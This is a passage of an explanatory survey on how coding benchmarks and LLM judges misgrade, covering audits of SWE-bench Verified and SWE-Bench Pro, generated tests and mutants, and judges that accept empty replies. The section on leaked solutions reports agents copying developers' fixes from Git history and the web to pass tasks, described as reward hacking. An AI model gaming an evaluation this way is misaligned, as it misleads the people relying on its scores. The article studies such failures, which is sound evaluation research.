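PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%. One of them was meant to fix a crash in SymPy, the algebra library. Under a certain setting, SymPy rejected every point with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, even when the coordinates were real numbers. The reference solution repaired the check. CodeStory's patch switched it off under that setting, which stopped the crash but also made SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

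A difference in behaviour is not always an error, so the researchers inspected a random sample of 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 to be incorrect and 4 to be correct. They could not judge the other 51 because neither the issue nor the project specified the expected behaviour. In one undecided case, a Matplotlib patch let users save a figure to a file but left one of the figure's attributes empty after reloading. The reference solution kept that attribute available, although nobody had requested this.

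From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (6.2 in the paper's abstract). They applied the sample's rate of wrong patches, 22 out of 77, to all 260 patches, which gives about 74. They then added 23 patches outside the 260 that had failed the projects' other tests, for a total of 97 out of 877.

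The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If they were all wrong, it would be about 31%. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of passing patches, which Li and colleagues mistakenly cite as the share that are incorrect.

### Generating extra tests with UTBoost

PatchDiff produces tests for one patch at a time. Yu, Zhu and colleagues wanted tests that a benchmark could reuse on every future patch. Their program, UTBoost, gives GPT-4o the issue, the original tests and an outline of the project. The model chooses the files, then the functions, then the lines where a new test belongs, and writes it. UTBoost runs the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' passing patches. When a patch's results differed from the reference solution's, two of the researchers reviewed the tests and the patch by hand to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

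The incorrect seaborn patch described earlier is one of the errors that UTBoost exposed. The patch failed a new test in which only one of the two inputs had missing values.

The researchers found 26 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

The researchers also found errors in how SWE-bench read the test results. The evaluation program extracts the name and result of each test from a text log. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description with the result on the next, and the program recorded the description as the name. In one task it listed a test called "Regression for #9362", though no test has that name. Correcting these mistakes changed the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong passes.

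Together the two corrections exposed 169 wrong passes, including a few that both exposed. Almost half of the 169 came from misread results rather than missing tests. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which put it level with the agent in second place.

### Deliberately wrong patches in SWE-ABS

UTBoost can detect a weak test suite only if some agent has already submitted a wrong patch that passes. SWE-ABS, which has the same first author, creates its own wrong patches and uses them to find weaknesses in the tests. It works on each task as follows:

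1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases.
2. It reviews these tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference solution, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A technique called program slicing starts from the changed lines and follows the variables backwards and forwards. This gives a list of the lines that influence the change or depend on it, within the same function or class.
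4. A coverage tool shows which of those lines the tests still don't run, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.
5. GPT-5 writes up to two deliberately wrong patches, known as mutants. Each should be related to the issue, contain a subtle error and still pass the original tests.
6. Language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant and whether it really behaves differently from the reference solution.
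7. If a wrong mutant passes the enlarged test suite, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a mutant turns out to be equivalent to the reference solution but fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

Program slicing and the coverage tool address coverage gaps, and the mutants address blind spots. One mutant involved an issue that asked Astropy, an astronomy library, to ignore case in a file format where "NO" marks a missing value. The reference solution converts each value to capitals before comparing it with "NO". The mutant would fail on "No" because it accepted just "NO" and "no", the only spellings in the original tests.

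Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the enlarged test suites to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. The researchers found a similar fall on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

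They measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests in use | Tasks with at least one rejected patch | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First set of new tests | 190 | 10.3 |
| With tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 |
| With tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.6 |

Most of the effect came from showing a capable model the reference solution and asking it for more tests. Running more of the relevant lines added only 1 point, while the mutants added more than 3. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that blind spots are more common than coverage gaps, although the first set of new tests probably closed gaps of both kinds.

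Many of the rejected patches contain errors that are hard to dispute. One issue was about the "Save as new" button in Django's administration pages, which creates a copy of a record. The button should depend on permission to add records, but Django checked for permission to change them. An agent's patch required both permissions, so a user who could add records but not change them still would not see the button.

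Two of the authors classified 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Yu, Cao and colleagues give 46% and 29% for these groups in their conference slides, and report only moderate agreement between the people who classified the patches.

### Why the estimates range from 1% to 20%

The studies give very different figures for the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified:

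| Study | Passing patches | Share found wrong | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112 | 22% | 5.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | 11% | 6.4 |
| UTBoost, as applied by Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| Li and colleagues | about 3,850 | 8.5% | 6.6 |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 |

The last column varies partly because the agents' original scores differ. If a fifth of an agent's passes are wrong, removing those passes lowers a score of 20% by 4 points but a score of 80% by 16 points. Aleithan and colleagues found the largest share of wrong passes in the table, but their agent had passed only 22.4% of the tasks, so its score fell by 5 points.

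The age of the agents does not explain why SWE-ABS rejected more patches than the two studies from 2025. Yu, Cao and colleagues also tested several models using the same simple agent program. Their tests rejected about 28% of the passing patches from GPT-4o, an older model that scored 23.2%, and about 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 74.4%. A larger share of the older, weaker model's passes were wrong, so testing older agents should have raised the 2025 estimates.

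The method matters much more. On the same patches, UTBoost's tests gave a figure of 1.0% and SWE-ABS's tests gave 19.8%. UTBoost used an older model, which wrote the tests without seeing the reference solution. Its tests rejected patches on only 10 tasks, compared with 251 for SWE-ABS. A low figure may just mean that the new tests were weak too.

The studies also required different amounts of proof before counting a patch as wrong. Wang and colleagues counted patches that failed the projects' existing tests as wrong without further review, but they did not treat a failed PatchDiff test as proof of an error. They inspected a sample of those patches by hand and extrapolated from it. UTBoost also manually reviewed the differences its generated tests revealed. SWE-ABS counted every patch that failed one of its final tests as wrong. Many patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided would be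 wrong by that rule.

Like SWE-ABS, Li and colleagues used altered reference solutions to find weaknesses, but they were stricter about which tests they kept. Seven agents have the same original score in both studies. SWE-ABS lowers their scores by 14.8 points on average, and the tests of Li and colleagues lower them by 7.3. The leading agent in the SWE-ABS study loses 16.6 points under SWE-ABS and 6.4 under the tests of Li and colleagues. Either SWE-ABS finds many errors that their tests miss, or it rejects more correct patches.

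### Whether the new tests reject correct patches

All these methods use the reference solution to define correct behaviour. But a reference solution contains arbitrary choices as well as necessary ones. A model that writes tests from it may turn an arbitrary choice into a requirement, and the tests would then reject valid alternatives. If this happened often, many of the supposed false positives would be correct solutions that the new tests wrongly rejected.

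One test generated in SWE-ABS enforced a limit that was not in the issue. The issue concerned a crash in pytest, the testing tool, when it displayed certain data. The developers' fix used a function that shortens long text, and they chose a maximum of 42 characters. The generated test required the output to stay within that maximum, so it would have rejected a correct patch that displayed more.

Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found such requirements in the tests for 53 tasks. They corrected those tests before calculating the headline results. When they exclude the 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of all passing patches, and the average drop in score shrinks from 14.6 to 11.2 points. Almost a quarter of the rejections therefore depend on tests that the researchers had to repair by hand.

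The paper describes 53 out of 500 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this share of tasks doesn't measure how many correct patches the final tests reject. The classification of 100 rejected patches doesn't measure this either, because the published categories are all types of error, with none for patches that a reviewer thought were correct.

A better check would be to have people judge rejected patches without knowing the verdict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the study of training tasks described earlier, did this for 15 patches. One reviewer judged 10 of them incorrect and the other judged 12. If a similar proportion held for SWE-ABS, between 13% and 16% of the passing patches would be wrong, instead of 19.8%. This range is only a rough guide, because the sample was tiny and the tests came from a different method, but it includes the 15.2% that remains without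 the 53 doubtful tasks.

The human review in the other studies protects better against this error, but not completely. Wang and colleagues confirmed an error in only 22 of the 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution, so a difference by itself is weak evidence of an error. UTBoost reviewed the differences its tests revealed but doesn't report how many were dismissed as harmless.

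To check the new tests automatically, Li and colleagues rewrote each reference solution without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another, and discarded any test that failed on a rewritten version. A language model then screened out tests that seemed specific to the reference solution. These filters removed 23% of the candidate tests. Two authors examined 66 of the patches that the remaining tests rejected and considered all of them invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper.

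The rewriting catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but it misses tests that demand an arbitrary behaviour, because every rewritten version keeps that behaviour. A rewritten pytest fix would still cut its output to 42 characters, so the faulty test would go undetected. Only the language-model screening and the authors' own review guard against such tests.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, requires every check added to a test suite to follow from the issue or the project's established public behaviour, not from how the reference solution works. Under this rule, the researchers strengthened 4,909 of 5,351 test suites that had accepted wrong patches. They then trained a model twice on the same tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other had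 reached at most 55.5 after 350. This is indirect evidence that the added checks mostly captured real requirements, since arbitrary checks would probably not have helped the model learn.

New tests can also be too lenient, which makes the estimates too low. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write test suites, then ran the suites on 2,636 deliberately wrong patches. DeepSeek-V3.1's suites detected only 36% of the patches. Newer models may do better, but a patch that passes one round of generated tests can still be wrong.

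The studies suggest that roughly 10% to 15% of the passing patches from the 2025 agents did not meet the specification. The lower figure is close to the results that rest largely on human review or strict filters, and the upper figure is the SWE-ABS result after excluding its doubtful tasks. METR's maintainers would not merge a much larger share, but they also objected to working code.

Those figures apply to tests that developers wrote for other purposes. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws in Python projects, uses a test that attempts the attack, together with the project's own functional tests. Of 119 patches that stopped the attack, 15 failed the functional tests because they broke something else. The researchers reviewed the 104 patches that passed both and judged 98 equivalent to the developers' fix and 6 incorrect. All 6 omitted conditions that the tests didn't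 cover.

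## Tests that reject correct code, and the net error of a benchmark

Unit tests also reject correct code, often because the developer built details of one patch into the test. Whether a published score is too high or too low depends on which is more common, wrong solutions that pass or correct ones that fail.

### Names, features and files that the task never mentions

Some tests require a function name that the model has no way of knowing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show type hints. The developers' solution included a new function called get_annotation, and their test file imports it. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and the tests in the file can't run.

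Other tests check features that the task doesn't request. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues with the nthroot_mod function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Tests can also depend on missing files or programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI built as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The repairs included a search for tests that read fixtures, which are data files prepared for a test, that nobody had created. In a task from Teleport, a tool for controlling access to servers, the missing item was a program called SoftHSM. Without it, the test was skipped, and the grader counted the skipped test as a failure.

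Even when a fixture exists, it can cause correct code to fail. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, every correct patch has to update a fixture called advanced.yml. The grading program also tried to change that file, could not apply its change to the edited version, and recorded a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs in total across Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3.

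A few tests contradict the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an OpenLibrary task that asks for a single space where the hidden test expects two. A Flipt test expects the operator "is not one of" to return false for a value that is not on the list. Flipt's developers had first written the operator incorrectly, and the benchmark uses their tests from before they noticed the mistake.

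*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measures how often tests reject correct code in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format. Two families of language models examined every check in the fail-to-pass tests. For each doubtful check, a coding agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution in the disputed detail. The researchers counted an error only if the tests rejected a fix that the models considered reasonable. The researchers found such errors in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks, or 55%. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified names and interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

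The researchers then tried to repair the tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue, without giving away the solution. On the repaired tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven, so the model had been able to do the task but had lacked a piece of information.

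Tests written by language models can be even stricter. In experiments on short programming exercises, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that these suites accepted only 4–44% of correct solutions, although nearly everything they accepted was correct. A suite that rejects almost everything will catch most wrong code, so a high catch rate is not evidence of a good suite. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct solution removed most of the problem.

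### OpenAI's audit of the tasks that o3 often failed

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

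OpenAI found serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that o3 often failed. Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The tests demanded particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked unrequested features in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI's sample could hardly have revealed lenient tests, so this result is only weak evidence against the SWE-ABS finding that a fifth of passing patches are wrong. If a test accepts wrong patches as well as right ones, o3 will usually pass it, and the task will not be among the 138. A task whose test rejects most correct patches will almost certainly be included. The sample could therefore reveal a lenient test only if o3 sometimes failed it anyway.

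The SWE-Gym study shows how much this selection matters. In its sample of original tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Wrong patches were spread much more evenly across levels of difficulty. They made up 26% of all distinct passing patches, and between 19% and 36% at every level where the model passed at all.

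In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified. They compared all 500 issues with the pull requests that supposedly resolved them and found a mismatch in 68. Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 14 (41%) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

Evaluators also tend to notice false negatives first, because they investigate failures more often than successes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, reports 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. One of the two lenient graders gave full marks to a program that was supposed to simulate a fluid but only evaluated formulas printed in the task description.

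SWE-bench Verified has tests that accept wrong patches and tests that reject correct ones, and for the strongest models the two errors may nearly cancel. If 10–15% of passing patches are wrong, a score of 80% is 8 to 12 points too high. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If those are among the 82 faulty tasks, GPT-5.2 failed at most 51 of them, so the rejection of correct patches lowered its score by at most about 10 points. This rough comparison gives no clear reason to think that the overall score was far too high or far too low.

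GPT-5.2 probably passed some of those 31 tasks from memory. In one Django task, the tests require an edit_only parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Over-strict tests therefore favour models trained on the original solution.

### Audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In the same article, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

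OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter checked every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of those 286, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of all 731). In a separate review of the same 286, five software engineers examined each task, and this process identified 249 as broken (34.1%).

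Most of the faults make a task unfairly hard. The agents found that weak tests were the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had let through. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which can't show that a test accepts incorrect code.

An independent auditor checked 100 randomly chosen tasks and posted the results online the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. The auditor, who used Claude for the analysis, instead named lenient tests as the most common fault. One task, from the web forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. The auditor suspected that the benchmark's makers had accepted any code change that touched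 a test file, even if the developers had only adapted old tests.

The two audits conflict less than they appear to. The 100 tasks were a random sample, whereas OpenAI's deeper reviews covered only suspicious tasks. SWE-Bench Pro also adds a list of requirements to each issue, and these lists often include details that no test checks. An auditor who compares the list with the tests will find many such gaps, but a gap affects the score only when a model gets that detail wrong.

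Scale AI and Reflection AI have since repaired the benchmark themselves. For the October 2026 version, Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing the faults that automated audits and a human auditor had reported. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. They classified each of these 480 tasks by its main change:

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or discarded |
|---|---|
| Fault in the grading program or its environment | 247 |
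| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
| Tests too weak | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution or test details | 22 |
| Other | 21 |

The top three rows list faults that make correct solutions fail. Not all of the 480 tasks were broken in practice, because most of the changes in the first row only limited a test run to the relevant part of the project. Engineers also rejected the reported fault in 45 tasks, which suggests that audits without such a review overcount faults.

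The repairs helped models considerably on some tasks. One task, from a security scanner called Vuls, required a program to list installed applications. The test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending from "Sample.app". After the engineers added that requirement, five systems solved the task, which no system had done before. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 tasks remaining in the repaired benchmark. That leaves few failures to explain, although the instructions now contain more detail and the models may have seen the public solutions in training.

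### Datacurve's 8.5% and 24%

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published an audit that counted attempts instead of tasks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, for about 900 attempts. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Its verdict differed from the test result on 32% of attempts.

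VentureBeat reported that the tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve uses similar wording on its own site, with figures of 8% and 25%. Most readers would take these as the false-positive rate f and the miss rate m, but they can't be. If θ is the share of correct attempts, the share of attempts on which the tests and the auditor disagree is

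θ × m + (1 − θ) × f.

This is a weighted average of m and f, so if those rates were 24% and 8.5%, it could not exceed 24%. The published 32% matches the sum of the two figures, so the figures appear to be shares of all attempts.

The actual error rates depend on how many attempts passed. Suppose that half of them did. For every 100 attempts, the results would be:

| | Auditor says correct | Auditor says incorrect | Total |
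|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accept | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Tests reject | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 65.5 | 34.5 | 100 |

The false-positive rate would then be 8.5 out of 34.5, or about 25%, three times the figure VentureBeat reported. The miss rate would be 24 out of 65.5, or about 37%.

The net effect on the score doesn't depend on this assumption. False positives add 8.5 points and false negatives subtract 24, so if the auditor is right, the benchmark understates the models' success rate by about 15 points. The understatement would disappear if the auditor wrongly approved about two-thirds of the patches counted as false negatives.

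The sample contained only 30 tasks, so a few bad ones could have had a large effect. Seven tasks whose tests rejected every correct patch would account for almost all of the 24% if the models solved them every time. That number is plausible, because if OpenAI is right that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, a random sample of 30 would contain about nine broken tasks.

Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, because it was launching its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks with hand-written tests that check what the code does rather than how it is written. Datacurve's auditor found that DeepSWE's tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%.

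An outside check suggests that DeepSWE has faults too. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each task's reference solution through that task's tests, and four of the 113 failed. The cause could be broken tasks, unreliable tests or a change in the software environment. All 113 had failed on Kim's first run, but that was because Kim's computer setup was missing a component, not because the benchmark was faulty.

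Cognition promotes its benchmark FrontierCode with a similar comparison. Lu and colleagues state in one place that it has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer classification errors of both kinds, which is a different claim. But their method does address over-strict tests. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that the grader accepts it. For some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names used in the submitted patch.

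### Solutions left in the test environment

SWE-Bench Pro supplied each project with its complete Git history, the record of all changes to the code. This included the later change that solved the task, so an agent could copy the developers' solution from it. Many of Datacurve's false positives arose this way rather than from weak tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied solutions in more than 12% of their reviewed attempts. The Gemini configurations did so in about 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Each model had 90 attempts, so the two Claude models copied solutions at least 22 times. If Datacurve counted all of these as false positives, they make up nearly 30% of the roughly 77 false positives in the audit.

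As with the leaked solutions in SWE-bench, the grader correctly accepts copied code that works. If only incorrect code counts as a false positive, removing the 22 copied solutions lowers the false-positive share from 8.5% to about 6% and raises the tests' net understatement to about 18 points.

Agents with internet access copied much more. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had a model examine all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most of these agents found it on the public web. Cursor then removed the Git history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again:

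| Model | Original score | Score with leaks closed | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The drop for Opus 4.8 equals 16% of its original passes, although it had copied 63% of them, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without help. Dan and colleagues saw a larger effect in one leading model. It had passed 351 tasks with solutions copied word for word from GitHub, and it still passed only 237 of them when the researchers blocked the site.

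Some evaluators had already closed these leaks in their own tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety says it hid the Git history and blocked GitHub addresses, but warns that more capable models might find other ways around these restrictions. Two published SWE-Bench Pro scores are therefore comparable only if both evaluators closed the same leaks.

### When the errors cancel

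Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out in an average score when they are equally common. They may be roughly equal on SWE-bench Verified for the strongest 2025 models, but according to Datacurve's figures they were not on SWE-Bench Pro. The balance also shifts as models improve, because a stronger model makes fewer incorrect attempts that a grader could wrongly pass and more correct ones that it could wrongly fail.

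A benchmark's average score can be accurate even when its tests misgrade individual tasks. The pylint test rejects most correct patches, and the Django password test accepts patches that fail on numeric passwords. These errors may cancel out in the average, but an evaluator who wants to know which tasks a model can do will get the wrong answer on both.

Tests that reject correct code matter most when evaluators concentrate on the hardest tasks. Tasks that no model has solved are the most likely to have faulty tests, so failures on them can be mistaken for a limit of current ability. Dan and colleagues formed a "Hard" subset of the repaired benchmark from 51 tasks that several families of models had failed, and later had to edit the instructions for 39 of them.

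Grader errors distort rankings because they affect some models more than others. When Wang, Xu and He removed the 68 mismatched tasks from SWE-bench Verified, pass rates rose by an average of 2.8 points, but one agent lost 0.2 points and another gained 4.5. Of the 131 agents, 84 changed rank, mostly by one or two places, and nine of the top ten positions went to different agents. Removing any 68 tasks would reorder some agents with nearly equal scores, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

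Leaked solutions distort rankings more severely. Opus 4.8 scored 87% before Cursor closed the leaks and 73% afterwards, so it would have ranked above a hypothetical model with a true score of 80% only while the leaks were open.

In June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because models had copied solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Because the tasks changed along with the grader, the switch doesn't show how much of the earlier ranking was due to grading errors. The current version of the index uses neither benchmark, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

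## Why model judges accept incorrect answers

To reject an incorrect answer, a model judge has to find an error or detect that something essential is missing. If it overlooks the problem, it will normally accept the answer. It can also accept a correct answer without understanding all of it, so superficial reading leads mainly to false positives.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes a kind of error that its automatic proof grader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, often misses. In a proof of an inequality, a model showed that a quantity A is at least as large as both B and C, then concluded that B is at least as large as C. This doesn't follow. For example, 7 is larger than both 5 and 6, but 5 is not larger than 6. The error is easy to miss because the step looks like a routine combination of two known facts.

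Incorrect answers from language models usually look like correct ones. They are fluent, follow the expected steps and end with a definite conclusion. Judges sometimes give credit for these features alone. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) examined 50 proofs for which its model grader's marks clearly differed from the experts'. The grader gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of its rubric or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claims were false. It also mistook fatal errors for small gaps in the explanation.

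Formatting seems to matter less. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, graded proofs somewhat more generously when they contained more LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas. The correlations were weak (about 0.17 and 0.16), and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

Model judges can be far more likely to accept an incorrect answer than to reject a correct one. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jain, Ahmed and colleagues in which model judges accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

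Human graders overlook errors too. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), 13 former mathematics competitors graded 5,062 proofs by language models. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders each, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. The researchers estimate that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that graders make mistakes independently. The true figure is probably higher, because two graders who overlook the same subtle error agree with each other.

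### Comparing final answers with a reference

Comparing a final answer with a reference is the easiest kind of judging. Luong and colleagues compared a judge of this type with human graders on 800 solutions to competition problems. The judge accepted only 1 of the 275 wrong answers (a 0.4% false-positive rate) and rejected 8 of the 525 correct ones (a 1.5% miss rate). They instructed the judge to mark a solution as incorrect if it could not find a clear final answer.

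Judges without such an instruction can accept replies that contain no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct reference answer and a reply with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a phrase that only announces a solution, so any acceptance was a false positive. They tried ten such replies on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics.

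| Judge | Empty replies accepted, average | Worst combination of reply and question set |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The rates also depended heavily on the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted less than 1% of empty replies to questions from a wide range of subjects, but 28% of empty replies to problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition.

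The question seems to be part of the cause. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the prompt and left only the reference and the reply, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on a set of school arithmetic problems fell from 88% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and reports a match without checking the reply. Removing the question helped much less on open-ended questions, where the rate fell from 62% to 50%, and they warn that judges often need the question in such cases.

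Their main remedy was further training. They kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model answers, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers. They then trained two Qwen models on the mixture. The smaller one accepted 0.1% of the empty replies on average, compared with 12.6% before training. An earlier judge trained on the ordinary examples alone already accepted only 1.1%, so most of the improvement came from those examples. The fragments mainly helped in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

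These rates are a poor guide to f on an ordinary benchmark, where nearly all wrong answers have some content. GPT-4o agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). A judge can therefore agree closely with people in a standard comparison and still accept half of the empty replies of a certain kind. The danger is greatest when a model runs out of time or space and submits an unfinished reply. Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this problem by automatically giving a score of zero to any model that still returned no valid proof after three more tries.

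### Correct final answers with faulty reasoning

A judge that compares only final answers will also accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. One problem in the collection by Luong and colleagues is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried only functions whose graph is a straight line, found the correct answer, g(x) = 5x, and declared it the unique solution without ruling out any other type of function.

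Dekoninck and colleagues checked the full solutions to problems where models had given the right final answer, to measure how often the reasoning was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when its reasoning also had to be correct, and o3 lost almost 30%. Grading only final answers therefore overstated o3's performance relative to Gemini's.

A judge that accepts a correct number reached through faulty reasoning is right to do so if the user only needs the number. If the benchmark is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, the accepted answer is a false positive, and comparing final answers more accurately would not prevent it.

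### Proofs graded against a rubric

A judge grading a proof has to check the argument itself, usually against a rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven judges on more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems. Specialists in mathematics and theoretical computer science also graded the proofs. Where possible, two specialists graded each problem and a third settled disagreements. The specialists and the judges scored each proof from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass.

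The human graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table below compares three of the judges with them. The miss rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick and the entire last column are calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Pass rate | False-positive rate (f) | Miss rate (m) | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
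| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the human one, but only because its errors partly cancel out. Out of 1,000 proofs with the same mix, it would accept 128 incorrect ones and reject 83 correct ones, so its pass rate would be only 4.5 points too high even though more than a fifth of its verdicts would be wrong.

The false-positive rates are this high partly because many of the incorrect proofs were nearly right. In some subjects, human graders gave a large number of proofs 0.75, for a sound structure with a few subtle but fatal gaps. The next mark on their scale, 0.9, was a pass, so a judge that marked such a proof one step too high produced a false positive.

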